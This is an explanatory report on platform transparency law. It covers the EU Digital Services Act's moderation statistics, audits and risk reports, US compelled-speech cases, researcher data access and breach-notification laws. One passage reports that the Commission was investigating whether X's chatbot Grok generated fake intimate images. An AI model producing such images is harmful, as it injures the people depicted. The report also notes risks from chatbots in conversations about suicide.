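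Auditors would find more errors if the Commission required this comparison, which would take little work now that both sources use similar categories. It would also help if auditors traced a random sample of decisions from a platform's internal records to the database, because a company can make its two public figures match even when both are wrong.

Research so far has mostly shown how unreliable the published numbers are. This is useful to regulators, but it does not establish whether publishing the numbers has led any platform to moderate better.

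### Compelled speech in the United States

A US law like the DSA would face a constitutional obstacle. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and this protection extends to companies. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that dictate the content of speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

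Courts apply a more lenient test to laws requiring commercial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts still disagree about how far the test applies beyond advertising.

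California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media platforms to give the state their terms of service and report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The reports also had to include how many posts the platforms had acted on in these categories. X sued to block the law. A trial judge refused, applying *Zauderer*, the more lenient test for compelled commercial disclosures, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It held that the reports weren't commercial speech because they made a company express a view on contentious political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirements probably failed because they went further than necessary to achieve California's goal of transparency.

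In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the disputed requirements and to pay about $346,000 of X's legal costs. Platforms still had to publish their terms of service.

New York had meanwhile passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which applies to social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. X sued again, arguing that the law was identical to California's "in all material respects", as MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025) reports. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the Ninth Circuit had wrongly decided the California case. According to JDJournal (2025), she argued that New York's law only requires platforms to disclose their practices, and doesn't interfere with their editorial decisions or make them adopt any viewpoint.

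In August 2026 Judge John Cronan agreed with the state and dismissed the case. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (Stempel, 2026) reports that he found the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that would help people make informed choices about using social media, even though some moderation policies are controversial. He wrote that speech doesn't stop being commercial "merely because it alludes to a matter of public debate" (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit, *Court says X must disclose its content moderation policies*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in New York, so nearly the same duty is now valid there but unenforceable in California. If the appeals court for New York upholds Cronan's ruling, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to settle the question. The answer matters beyond social media, since xAI has made a compelled-speech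 argument against California's law on AI training data.

X's best argument is that disclosure pressures companies to delete lawful posts. A company that reports taking no action against "hate speech" can expect bad headlines and perhaps a call from the attorney general, and it can avoid both by deleting more. The state could then use disclosure to bring about removals that the Constitution forbids it to order. The states can answer that users have an interest in knowing a platform's rules before they join, and that a company remains free to report that it has no policy on hate speech. X already publishes detailed counts in the EU, so it cannot easily argue that compiling them is too burdensome.

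New York's highest court ruled on a related question in June 2026, in a case about a separate law that requires platforms to have a policy on hateful conduct. It held that companies need not follow the state's definition of hateful conduct, which makes the law likely to survive, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports.

The legality of requiring platforms to explain individual removals is less certain. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that, among other things, required platforms to explain removals to the users affected, much as the DSA does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether these duties are constitutional. The lower courts must consider whether explaining so many decisions would unduly burden the platforms' own expression.

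US lawmakers therefore face a trade-off. A law that lets each platform count removals under its own rules is easier to defend, because the company only describes what it already does. But the early European reports showed that comparing such counts reveals little. Comparable figures need common categories, and X's objection becomes stronger as the categories a state chooses become more contentious. A state could avoid much of the problem by starting with common definitions of neutral terms, such as what counts as one removal, a successful appeal or an automated decision.

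## Yearly risk assessments and outside audits of platforms

The DSA also requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the dangers of their services every year and take steps to reduce them, because counts of removed posts don't measure how much harm remains on a platform or show whether its design adds to that harm. The yearly audits cover this work too.

### The yearly cycle

A company has four months to comply once the Commission notifies it of its designation. After that, the cycle has five steps:

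1. The company assesses the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service.
2. It adopts measures against them, which must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and reports to the Commission and to the national regulator where it is based.
3. An auditor, which the company chooses and pays, examines whether the company complies with the DSA and recommends changes where it doesn't.
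4. The company answers the recommendations in writing and must give reasons for any it rejects.
5. Within three months of receiving the audit, the company publishes these reports.

The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks covers illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children or people's well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

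A company must also assess these risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) gives the example of TikTok, which overlooked this step for a program that rewarded people for using its app and later withdrew the program from the EU. This is one of the few cases in which the duty visibly changed a product, and the Commission had to intervene to bring about the change.

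According to the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, companies may redact from the published versions confidential information and anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. They must justify each redaction to the regulators and should black out the text so that readers can see how much is missing.

The public sees the reports long after the Commission does, because the publication deadline depends on the audit. The first 19 services had to complete a risk assessment by about September 2023. They published their first assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*.

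### Who sets the standard

The DSA names only broad categories of risk. Each company breaks them down into specific risks, scores these for probability and severity, and decides which scores require action. Booking.com, for example, lists the risk that someone will offer unlicensed accommodation on its site. Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, notes that some traders outside the EU may not know EU product safety law.

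Regulators could narrow this discretion by describing what a good assessment contains. The DSA requires the board of national regulators to publish a yearly report that includes best practices. But the board's second report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) lists the measures companies use without calling any of them "best" or even "good", and says that nothing in it is guidance on compliance. The board plans to identify best practices as experience accumulates. That caution made sense in the first year, when nobody had done such an assessment, but by 2026 companies had done several and still had no official standard for most risks.

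Most auditors chose not to fill the gap with their own reading of the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined most of the 2024 audits and found that auditors often used the DSA's text as their test and added the company's definition of any vague term. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle certain complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give legal interpretations. A company can therefore pass an audit by meeting a standard it wrote for itself.

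The auditors have a partial excuse, since the EU's audit rules require them to take account of the company's benchmarks. But Holznagel argues that the DSA requires them to assess compliance with the law, which they can't do without deciding what the law means.

Auditors choose the tests they run, and in 2024 these were mostly limited. EY said it checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission", and Holznagel found no sign of large-scale testing. The DSA also requires Facebook and Instagram to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling users. Campaigners had complained that this setting did not stay on. Anyone with a phone could have checked this, but EY did not raise the problem.

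The biggest omission concerns the software that decides what users see. EY compared YouTube's documentation and code with its public description of the main factors behind its recommendations, but expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in other audits. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reflect their programmers' biases, but these seem more like reasons to test them.

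### Better marks and a replaced auditor

The published audit results improved between the first two rounds. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026), written by three KPMG employees, compares the audits of 19 services in 2024 with those of 23 in 2025. The share of duties with a positive opinion rose from 72% to 79%, and the share with a negative one fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. Most services still failed on at least one duty. According to KPMG, the 2025 failures were most common in content moderation, especially complaint handling.

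KPMG sees a measurable improvement in compliance. There probably was some, because a company can fix a missing policy or form once an auditor points it out. But KPMG is itself one of the auditors, and its figures for the second round include services that were not in the first. The shares also add up to 100% without a category for duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they seem to leave those duties out.

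Those missing verdicts matter most for the duties to assess and reduce risks. Albert reviewed all 19 audits from 2024 and found mostly positive opinions on these duties, generally because the company had a documented process. Some auditors withheld their verdict on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of the Commission's investigations, as some had for the database of removals. The auditors' industry group had recommended this in many such cases because the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, the public got no independent judgment on the companies that regulators doubted most.

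X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry group's advice. Although the Commission was investigating X too, FTI gave it the only negative opinions on risk management in that round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it.

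X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the next audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld judgment on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows a company to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically. But an audit puts little pressure on a company that can replace a critical auditor with one likely to stay silent. The Commission could prevent this by stating that auditors must give an opinion even during an investigation.

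### What the reports leave out

According to PYMNTS, most of the 2025 reports, except Google's, contained little about generative AI as a whole. A year later, the reports discussed it under almost every topic. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Google had added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. It mostly described such images as coming from elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated them.

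The 2026 reports also covered child safety in more detail. Most companies compared their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Meta said it had "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting onto its service and of criminals recruiting minors there. Companies evidently write more specific reports when a regulator specifies what it expects, but Scott and Jahangir say the reports don't show whether children are any safer.

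Every round has drawn the same complaint. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, compares how seven services' reports covered elections and public debate in 2024 and 2025. It describes long lists of measures with no baseline figures, measured outcomes or comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The services mostly blamed "bad actors" and said little about whether their own ranking systems or payments to creators made matters worse. Facebook's and Instagram's reports were nearly identical, even though Instagram has younger users and its creators influence politics. LinkedIn did somewhat better because it considered whether its design could worsen harm.

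These advocacy groups want stricter enforcement, and they looked at only one area of risk. But ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), which covers five platforms and focuses on civic freedoms, also found too little information to support the companies' claims.

When companies do give figures, they often count their own actions. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. That count doesn't show whether TikTok labels most AI-generated videos or a small fraction. TikTok could estimate the share it labels by having people examine a random sample of videos.

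The same applies to removals. Suppose a platform deletes 10 million scam ads one year and 15 million the next (invented numbers). It may have become better at catching scams, or scammers may have placed more ads. A random sample showing that scams had fallen from 2% to 1% of all the ads people saw would be much better evidence of progress, and an auditor could check it by drawing its own sample.

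### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads had appeared billions of times in the EU. A typical ad leads to a fraudulent website that asks for payment details.

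The Commission said that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the risk was, or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures who seem to have made money from an investment. It also said that Meta failed to adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools to report them. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed "largely unchanged" over the company's first four yearly reports.

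These findings are preliminary. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it, and the final decision may differ.

Still, the case illustrates what yearly reports can add. If a company describes much the same danger four years in a row, a regulator can argue that the company knew and did too little, whereas after a single report the company can say it is working on the problem. The 2024 audit contributed less because EY had withheld its opinion on these duties.

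The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024, seven months before Meta published its first reports, so the reports did not prompt the case. The Commission says it relied on public evidence from outside Meta, the company's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The reports later helped the Commission argue that Meta had failed to learn from experience.

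### Pornhub and AliExpress

Pornhub's auditor was much stricter. FTI, the firm that X replaced, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would threaten adults' privacy and push people toward less safe sites. The privacy concern has some merit, since a leaked list of visitors to a pornography site could do real damage. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected Pornhub's reasoning. They also report that Pornhub again refused site-wide age checks in its 2026 assessment, so the two failed audits did not change its policy.

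The Commission opened proceedings against Pornhub and three other pornography sites in May 2025, about six months before that year's audits became public. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches an investigation into four pornographic platforms* reports that the Commission said it had "sufficient evidence" despite the sites' claims to have reduced the risks. The Commission may already have received Pornhub's audit privately, but its reported reasons concern the sites' own safeguards.

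In March 2026 it reached the preliminary view that all four had broken the law. Euronews (2026) reports that the investigation drew on the sites' internal risk reports, data and other documents. Where those reports identified risks, they focused on business concerns such as reputational damage rather than the dangers to young users. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said that the findings were not a final decision and that it shared the aim of protecting minors.

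Of the three cases, only the one against AliExpress, a Chinese-owned marketplace, has led to a fine. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This is the largest fine so far under the DSA, and more than four times X's fine for its transparency failures. Temu had been fined €200 million a few months earlier (Corder, 2026).

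AliExpress had failed to assess whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and had overestimated how well its system found and removed them. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) advises other platforms that they will need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show their measures work. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and, according to DW, plans to appeal. In Tech Policy Press's *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*, the company said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements.

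| Service | Commission opened its case | First published risk report | Auditor's opinion on the duties at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Late 2024 | None in 2024, because of the case | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | Late 2024 | None in 2024, because of the case | Preliminary findings on scam ads, December 2026 |
| Pornhub | May 2025 | Late 2025 | Non-compliant in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary findings, March 2026 |

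In all three cases the Commission began before the company's first published report could have alerted it, and then relied on its own investigation.

The Commission opened its broader investigation of X in December 2023, partly because of what it had found in X's first risk report, which the public could not read at the time. X had sent the report to the Commission that September. A journalist asked to see it 12 days later, but the Commission refused. X published a redacted version in November 2024, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing.

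The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, looked into the refusal. The Commission argued that releasing the report would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) found maladministration because the Commission had presumed that the whole report was confidential without examining what it could release. She recommended that the Commission carry out this examination, but *Ombudswoman regrets Commission's handling of access request for X's assessment* (2026) records that it did not follow her advice.

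So far the reports have been more useful to the Commission than to the public, mainly because the Commission gets them earlier, sees them without redactions and can demand the evidence behind them. This gives companies a reason to write cautiously, since a frank account of a persistent problem may later support a fine. The AliExpress decision also gives them some reason to be frank, because it penalizes a company for an overly optimistic assessment. But that incentive will work only if the Commission regularly checks companies' claims.

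### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings a leading AI developer into this system. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI counted an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months ending in March. That is about three and a half times the DSA's threshold, even though it excludes people who use ChatGPT only to chat.

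Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' questions, including by searching the web. The duties clearly cover the search function, but it is less certain whether they also cover conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching.

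Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's search function from its chat function. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. But the DSA also requires a company to assess its service's "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one. Including chat makes more sense for some of the risks on the DSA's list. A teenager who discusses suicide with ChatGPT may never trigger a web search, so an assessment limited to search could miss one of the most serious dangers.

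OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and address ChatGPT's systemic risks, undergo yearly audits, report on its moderation, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its ads. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI had announced that advertisers would be able to reach ChatGPT users across Europe. These duties are separate from the risk reports that other laws require on AI models themselves.

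OpenAI will be as free to define its own risks and measures as the platforms were. A useful report would include figures that outsiders could check, such as how often ChatGPT gives the wrong voting date before an election, measured with the same questions each year.

OpenAI's first public risk assessment may not appear until about April 2028, because the first audit is due one year after the duties begin to apply and the company will then have up to three months to publish. The Commission encourages companies to publish their first-year assessments too, but says the DSA doesn't require it, so OpenAI could lawfully keep its first one private. A journalist who asked the Commission for a copy might get the same answer as the one who asked for X's.

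## Researchers' access to platform data

Removal counts and risk reports contain what a company has chosen to measure. Researchers usually want the underlying records, such as the posts themselves, how many people saw each one and what the platform recommended to whom.

In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups before the election. The Markup, a news organization, was paying a panel of Facebook users to share what appeared on their screens, and in January 2021 it reported that the recommendations had continued. Senator Ed Markey demanded an explanation, and Facebook blamed technical problems. Zuckerberg also promised to keep political groups out of recommendations permanently, but that June The Markup found Facebook still recommending them. A written report from Facebook might have repeated Zuckerberg's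 claim in good faith, because the company apparently didn't know that its software was failing.

Safety measures raise the same difficulty. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to independently check whether such measures work. For example, if many teenagers avoided the limits by lying about their age, Meta's count of accounts with a limit would not show this.

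### How voluntary access shrank

Until the DSA, researchers mostly depended on what companies were willing to offer. In 2018 Facebook agreed to give academics data on the web links its users posted and viewed, through a body called Social Science One. Work on privacy protections delayed the main data set until February 2020. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the data set with Facebook's public report on its most viewed content, and the numbers didn't match. Facebook admitted that the data set left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. The company apologized and called the omission a technical error.

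Leaving these people out was especially damaging to research on politics. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that political links make up 10% of the links politically active users see and 2% of those everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see equally many links, the true average is 6%, but the data set would give 10%. Researchers had worked with the faulty data for a year and a half, and Giglietto found the error only because he had a second source.

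Researchers at New York University collected their own data on Facebook ads. Thousands of volunteers installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's own archive of political ads left out most of this targeting information. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, including that of Laura Edelson, who helped measure how many political ads Facebook had missed. This also cut off the researchers' access to the ad archive.

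Twitter let academics download posts in bulk for free until 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. NetLab UFRJ found that by 2025 a subscription cost between $200 and $5,000 a month. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts. But most news organizations cannot use it, and approved researchers who query it with their own software must work in a controlled environment and cannot export the raw data.

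### Are the privacy reasons convincing?

Companies usually cite privacy and security to justify these limits, and researchers have given them reason to. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a Cambridge University psychologist used a personality quiz to gather data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to a political consultancy. The FTC later fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy.

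Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the FTC when it suspended the New York University researchers. Within days an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, because the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' own posts or information about their friends. Facebook's better argument was that it cannot let every outsider who promises to behave well collect data from its site, but that is a reason to check researchers' methods, which Facebook could have done here.

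Musk said that scammers were using Twitter's free access to run large numbers of bots. This might justify restricting who can post automatically, but academics only needed to read posts, and Twitter had already vetted them. A high price doesn't protect anyone's privacy either. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X offered approved researchers access equivalent to what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, similarly said in a keynote that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers (summarized in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

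Privacy is a much stronger reason to protect information that users never made public, such as what each person watched. One solution is a secure environment, where researchers analyze the data on someone else's computers and take away only results. This protects users well, but if the company runs the environment, researchers must trust the company to supply complete data. The faulty Facebook data set is a reason to let researchers collect some data independently too.

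### Public data under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA made access a legal duty for very large platforms and search engines. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

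This rule has applied to the first designated platforms since August 2023, but each company still decides which researchers meet the conditions. According to Marsh and Seiling, X had no defined process for the first five months and approved nobody. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on applications part-time, and X sometimes rejected an application for a reason other than the one it had asked the researcher about.

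The December 2025 decision to fine X, which partly concerned researchers, settled several disputed points. A platform may not charge researchers for public data unless it also offers a free alternative. It may not reject them because they live outside the EU or have no university post. Its terms of service may not forbid qualified researchers from *scraping* (copying public pages with software). Researchers don't need to ask permission first, though a platform may block a scraper until its operator shows that she qualifies. Marsh has an interest in the result because he works for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that Facebook threatened over its research in 2021, but the ruling is useful to anyone who needs to check a company's official data. People who test AI models have sought similar legal protection.

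NetLab UFRJ applied to X for free access in October 2025. X rejected the request that December, the month of the fine, without further explanation. X has turned down about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to another conference report on Bruns's blog, Snurblog. Approval doesn't guarantee good data. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research interface as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

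### The cases against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also breaking this rule. It said their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) notes that this could hinder research on whether children see harmful content.

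Both companies disputed the findings and said they had already made changes (Tar, 2025, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, TikTok also argued that easing its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to obey both that law and the DSA. This concern has some merit even for public posts, because researchers may still have copies of posts that their writers have deleted. But the DSA already requires researchers to protect personal data, and TikTok's concern doesn't explain why the data it does provide should be incomplete.

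More than a year later, neither case has produced a final decision on researchers' access. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the findings against Meta were still unresolved on 30 November 2026. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no fine for TikTok, whose only settlement since the findings concerned its advertising archive.

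Meta did settle other parts of its case that day by promising simpler ways to report illegal content and appeal against removals. A spokesperson said the Commission had reached no such agreements in its other investigations because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission is also still examining whether Meta provides an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time. It opened that part of the case in April 2024, when Meta was preparing to close CrowdTangle.

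### Requests for non-public data

Since late October 2025 researchers have also been able to request data that companies keep to themselves, such as records of what their software recommended, results of internal experiments, or posts that users reported. This takes four steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
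2. That regulator checks whether the researcher and the project meet the DSA's conditions.
3. If they do, it sends the company a formal request and specifies how the company must provide access.
4. The company supplies the data or, within 15 days, asks the regulator to change the request.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need the requested data for the requested period, study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge.

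The company can object only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. When it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept that alternative. This makes refusing harder than under the public-data rule, where the company judges applications itself.

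So far the process has stalled before companies get a chance to object. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September Weller said that regulators still had not approved any applications.

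Tech Policy Press calculates that the process should take at most 175 working days, or nearly nine months, with a first answer after about four months. An application submitted on the first day should therefore have completed the process around July 2026. Regulators often go through several rounds of questions before they consider approving an application, which probably accounts for much of the delay.

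On the day the online portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied for data to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator replied after about 80 working days that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also said too little about data security, their independence from commercial interests, why they needed the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

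They mostly blame themselves. They had applied before regulators published much of their guidance, partly to test the system, and had treated the process like a grant application when it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, and they accept that data this sensitive needs strict safeguards. Both points seem right, but these demands will favor large universities that can afford the help. And because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, one regulator has to handle most applications.

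Applicants also have to work out what to request. The rules require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. It is hard to show that a particular dataset is necessary without knowing it exists.

This route will matter most for ChatGPT, once the DSA's duties apply to it, because conversations with ChatGPT are private. Researchers can read public posts on X without anyone's help, but to learn how often ChatGPT gives users dangerous medical advice, they would need OpenAI's records, with strong protection for the people in them.

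### Access in the EU, Britain and Brazil

In 2025 NetLab UFRJ tested how well researchers could obtain data from 15 platforms in Brazil, the EU and the UK. It gave separate scores, from 0 to 100, for data on public posts and data on advertisements. The criteria included how easy the data was to get, whether it was complete, consistent and up to date, and how well the company documented it. The ability to download structured data counted heavily. The table gives the score ranges for five of the best-known platforms.

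| Platform and type of data | Brazil | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, public posts | 81–100 | 81–100 | 81–100 |
| X, public posts | 61–80 | 61–80 | 61–80 |
| TikTok, public posts | 0 | 41–60 | 41–60 |
| Facebook and Instagram, public posts | 1–20 | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| Facebook and Instagram, ads | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 |
| YouTube, ads | 1–20 | 61–80 | 41–60 |
| TikTok, ads | 0 | 61–80 | 61–80 |
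| X, ads | 0 | 1–20 | 0 |

Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, was the only other platform to score above 80 for public posts. Six platforms, including Snapchat, Pinterest and WhatsApp, scored zero for posts everywhere.

X scored far higher than Facebook on public posts, even though X rejected NetLab's application and Meta approved it. X's score reflects what paying customers can get. Facebook lost most of its points because Meta doesn't let researchers download structured data from the controlled environment, so a reader who thinks such environments are a reasonable way to protect users would rank Facebook higher. Meta's advertising data scored better in the UK than in the EU mainly because Meta still sells political ads in the UK and lets people export data on them.

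Even so, the EU's rules seem to have improved access to advertisements much more than access to posts. One likely reason is that the DSA requires companies to open their advertising archives to everyone, whereas researchers who want data on posts usually need the company's approval. YouTube's score for access to posts is as high in Brazil, which has no comparable law, as in the EU, so a company can provide good access when it wants to.

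A British law of June 2025 allows the government to create a system giving online safety researchers access to platform data, but the government must first make further regulations. A Brazilian law in force since March 2026 entitles academic institutions to data for research on how platforms affect children, but NetLab UFRJ notes that the law sets out no procedure for obtaining the data.

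## Notices of data breaches and cyber incidents

A duty to report data breaches begins with an incident, whereas most transparency duties follow a calendar or begin when someone asks for information. In the US, state laws require companies to notify people whose personal data may have been stolen, and a federal rule requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks.

### A letter to each victim

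California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in July 2003. If a company or state agency learns that an intruder has probably obtained unencrypted personal data, such as names with Social Security numbers, it must promptly notify the Californians affected. The law was meant to help residents protect themselves and to give companies a reason to improve their security.

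In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required it to. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified people across the country, and the total eventually reached about 163,000. Other states soon began copying California. By 2018 all fifty had a law, according to Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

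A breach notice has a much clearer recipient than a risk report. The company usually knows whose records it lost and how to reach them, so the people affected don't have to search for the information or work out whether it applies to them. They can also act on it by changing a password, canceling a card or freezing their credit file, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in their name. These steps are only a partial remedy, because people can't easily change their Social Security numbers or make stolen medical records private again. A Facebook user who reads in a risk report that scam ads are a problem has no equally obvious next step, and an AI safety incident may have no identifiable victims to notify.

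### Did identity theft fall?

Because states adopted their laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, did this with complaints that victims sent to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Texas's law took effect in 2005 and Michigan's in 2007, for example. If complaints grew more slowly in Texas than in Michigan between those dates, the law might be the reason. The researchers made such comparisons for all 50 states at once, in six-month periods. In simplified form, their model was:

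log(complaints) = state effect + period effect + β × law in force (1 or 0) + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect for national trends. The other factors include income, unemployment and laws that let people freeze their credit files. β gives the approximate percentage change in identity theft associated with a breach law. On average, identity theft was 6.1% lower with a law.

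This estimate would be misleading if states had passed these laws because their identity theft was rising unusually fast. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Chance also affected the timing. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage to a series of accidents, including a spelling mistake and a separate worry about digital signatures.

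The size of the effect is less certain. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. A later working paper estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers used complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of complaints, the reduction was 4.1% and only marginally significant. They found some evidence of a reduction a year after a law took effect, but none after 18 months.

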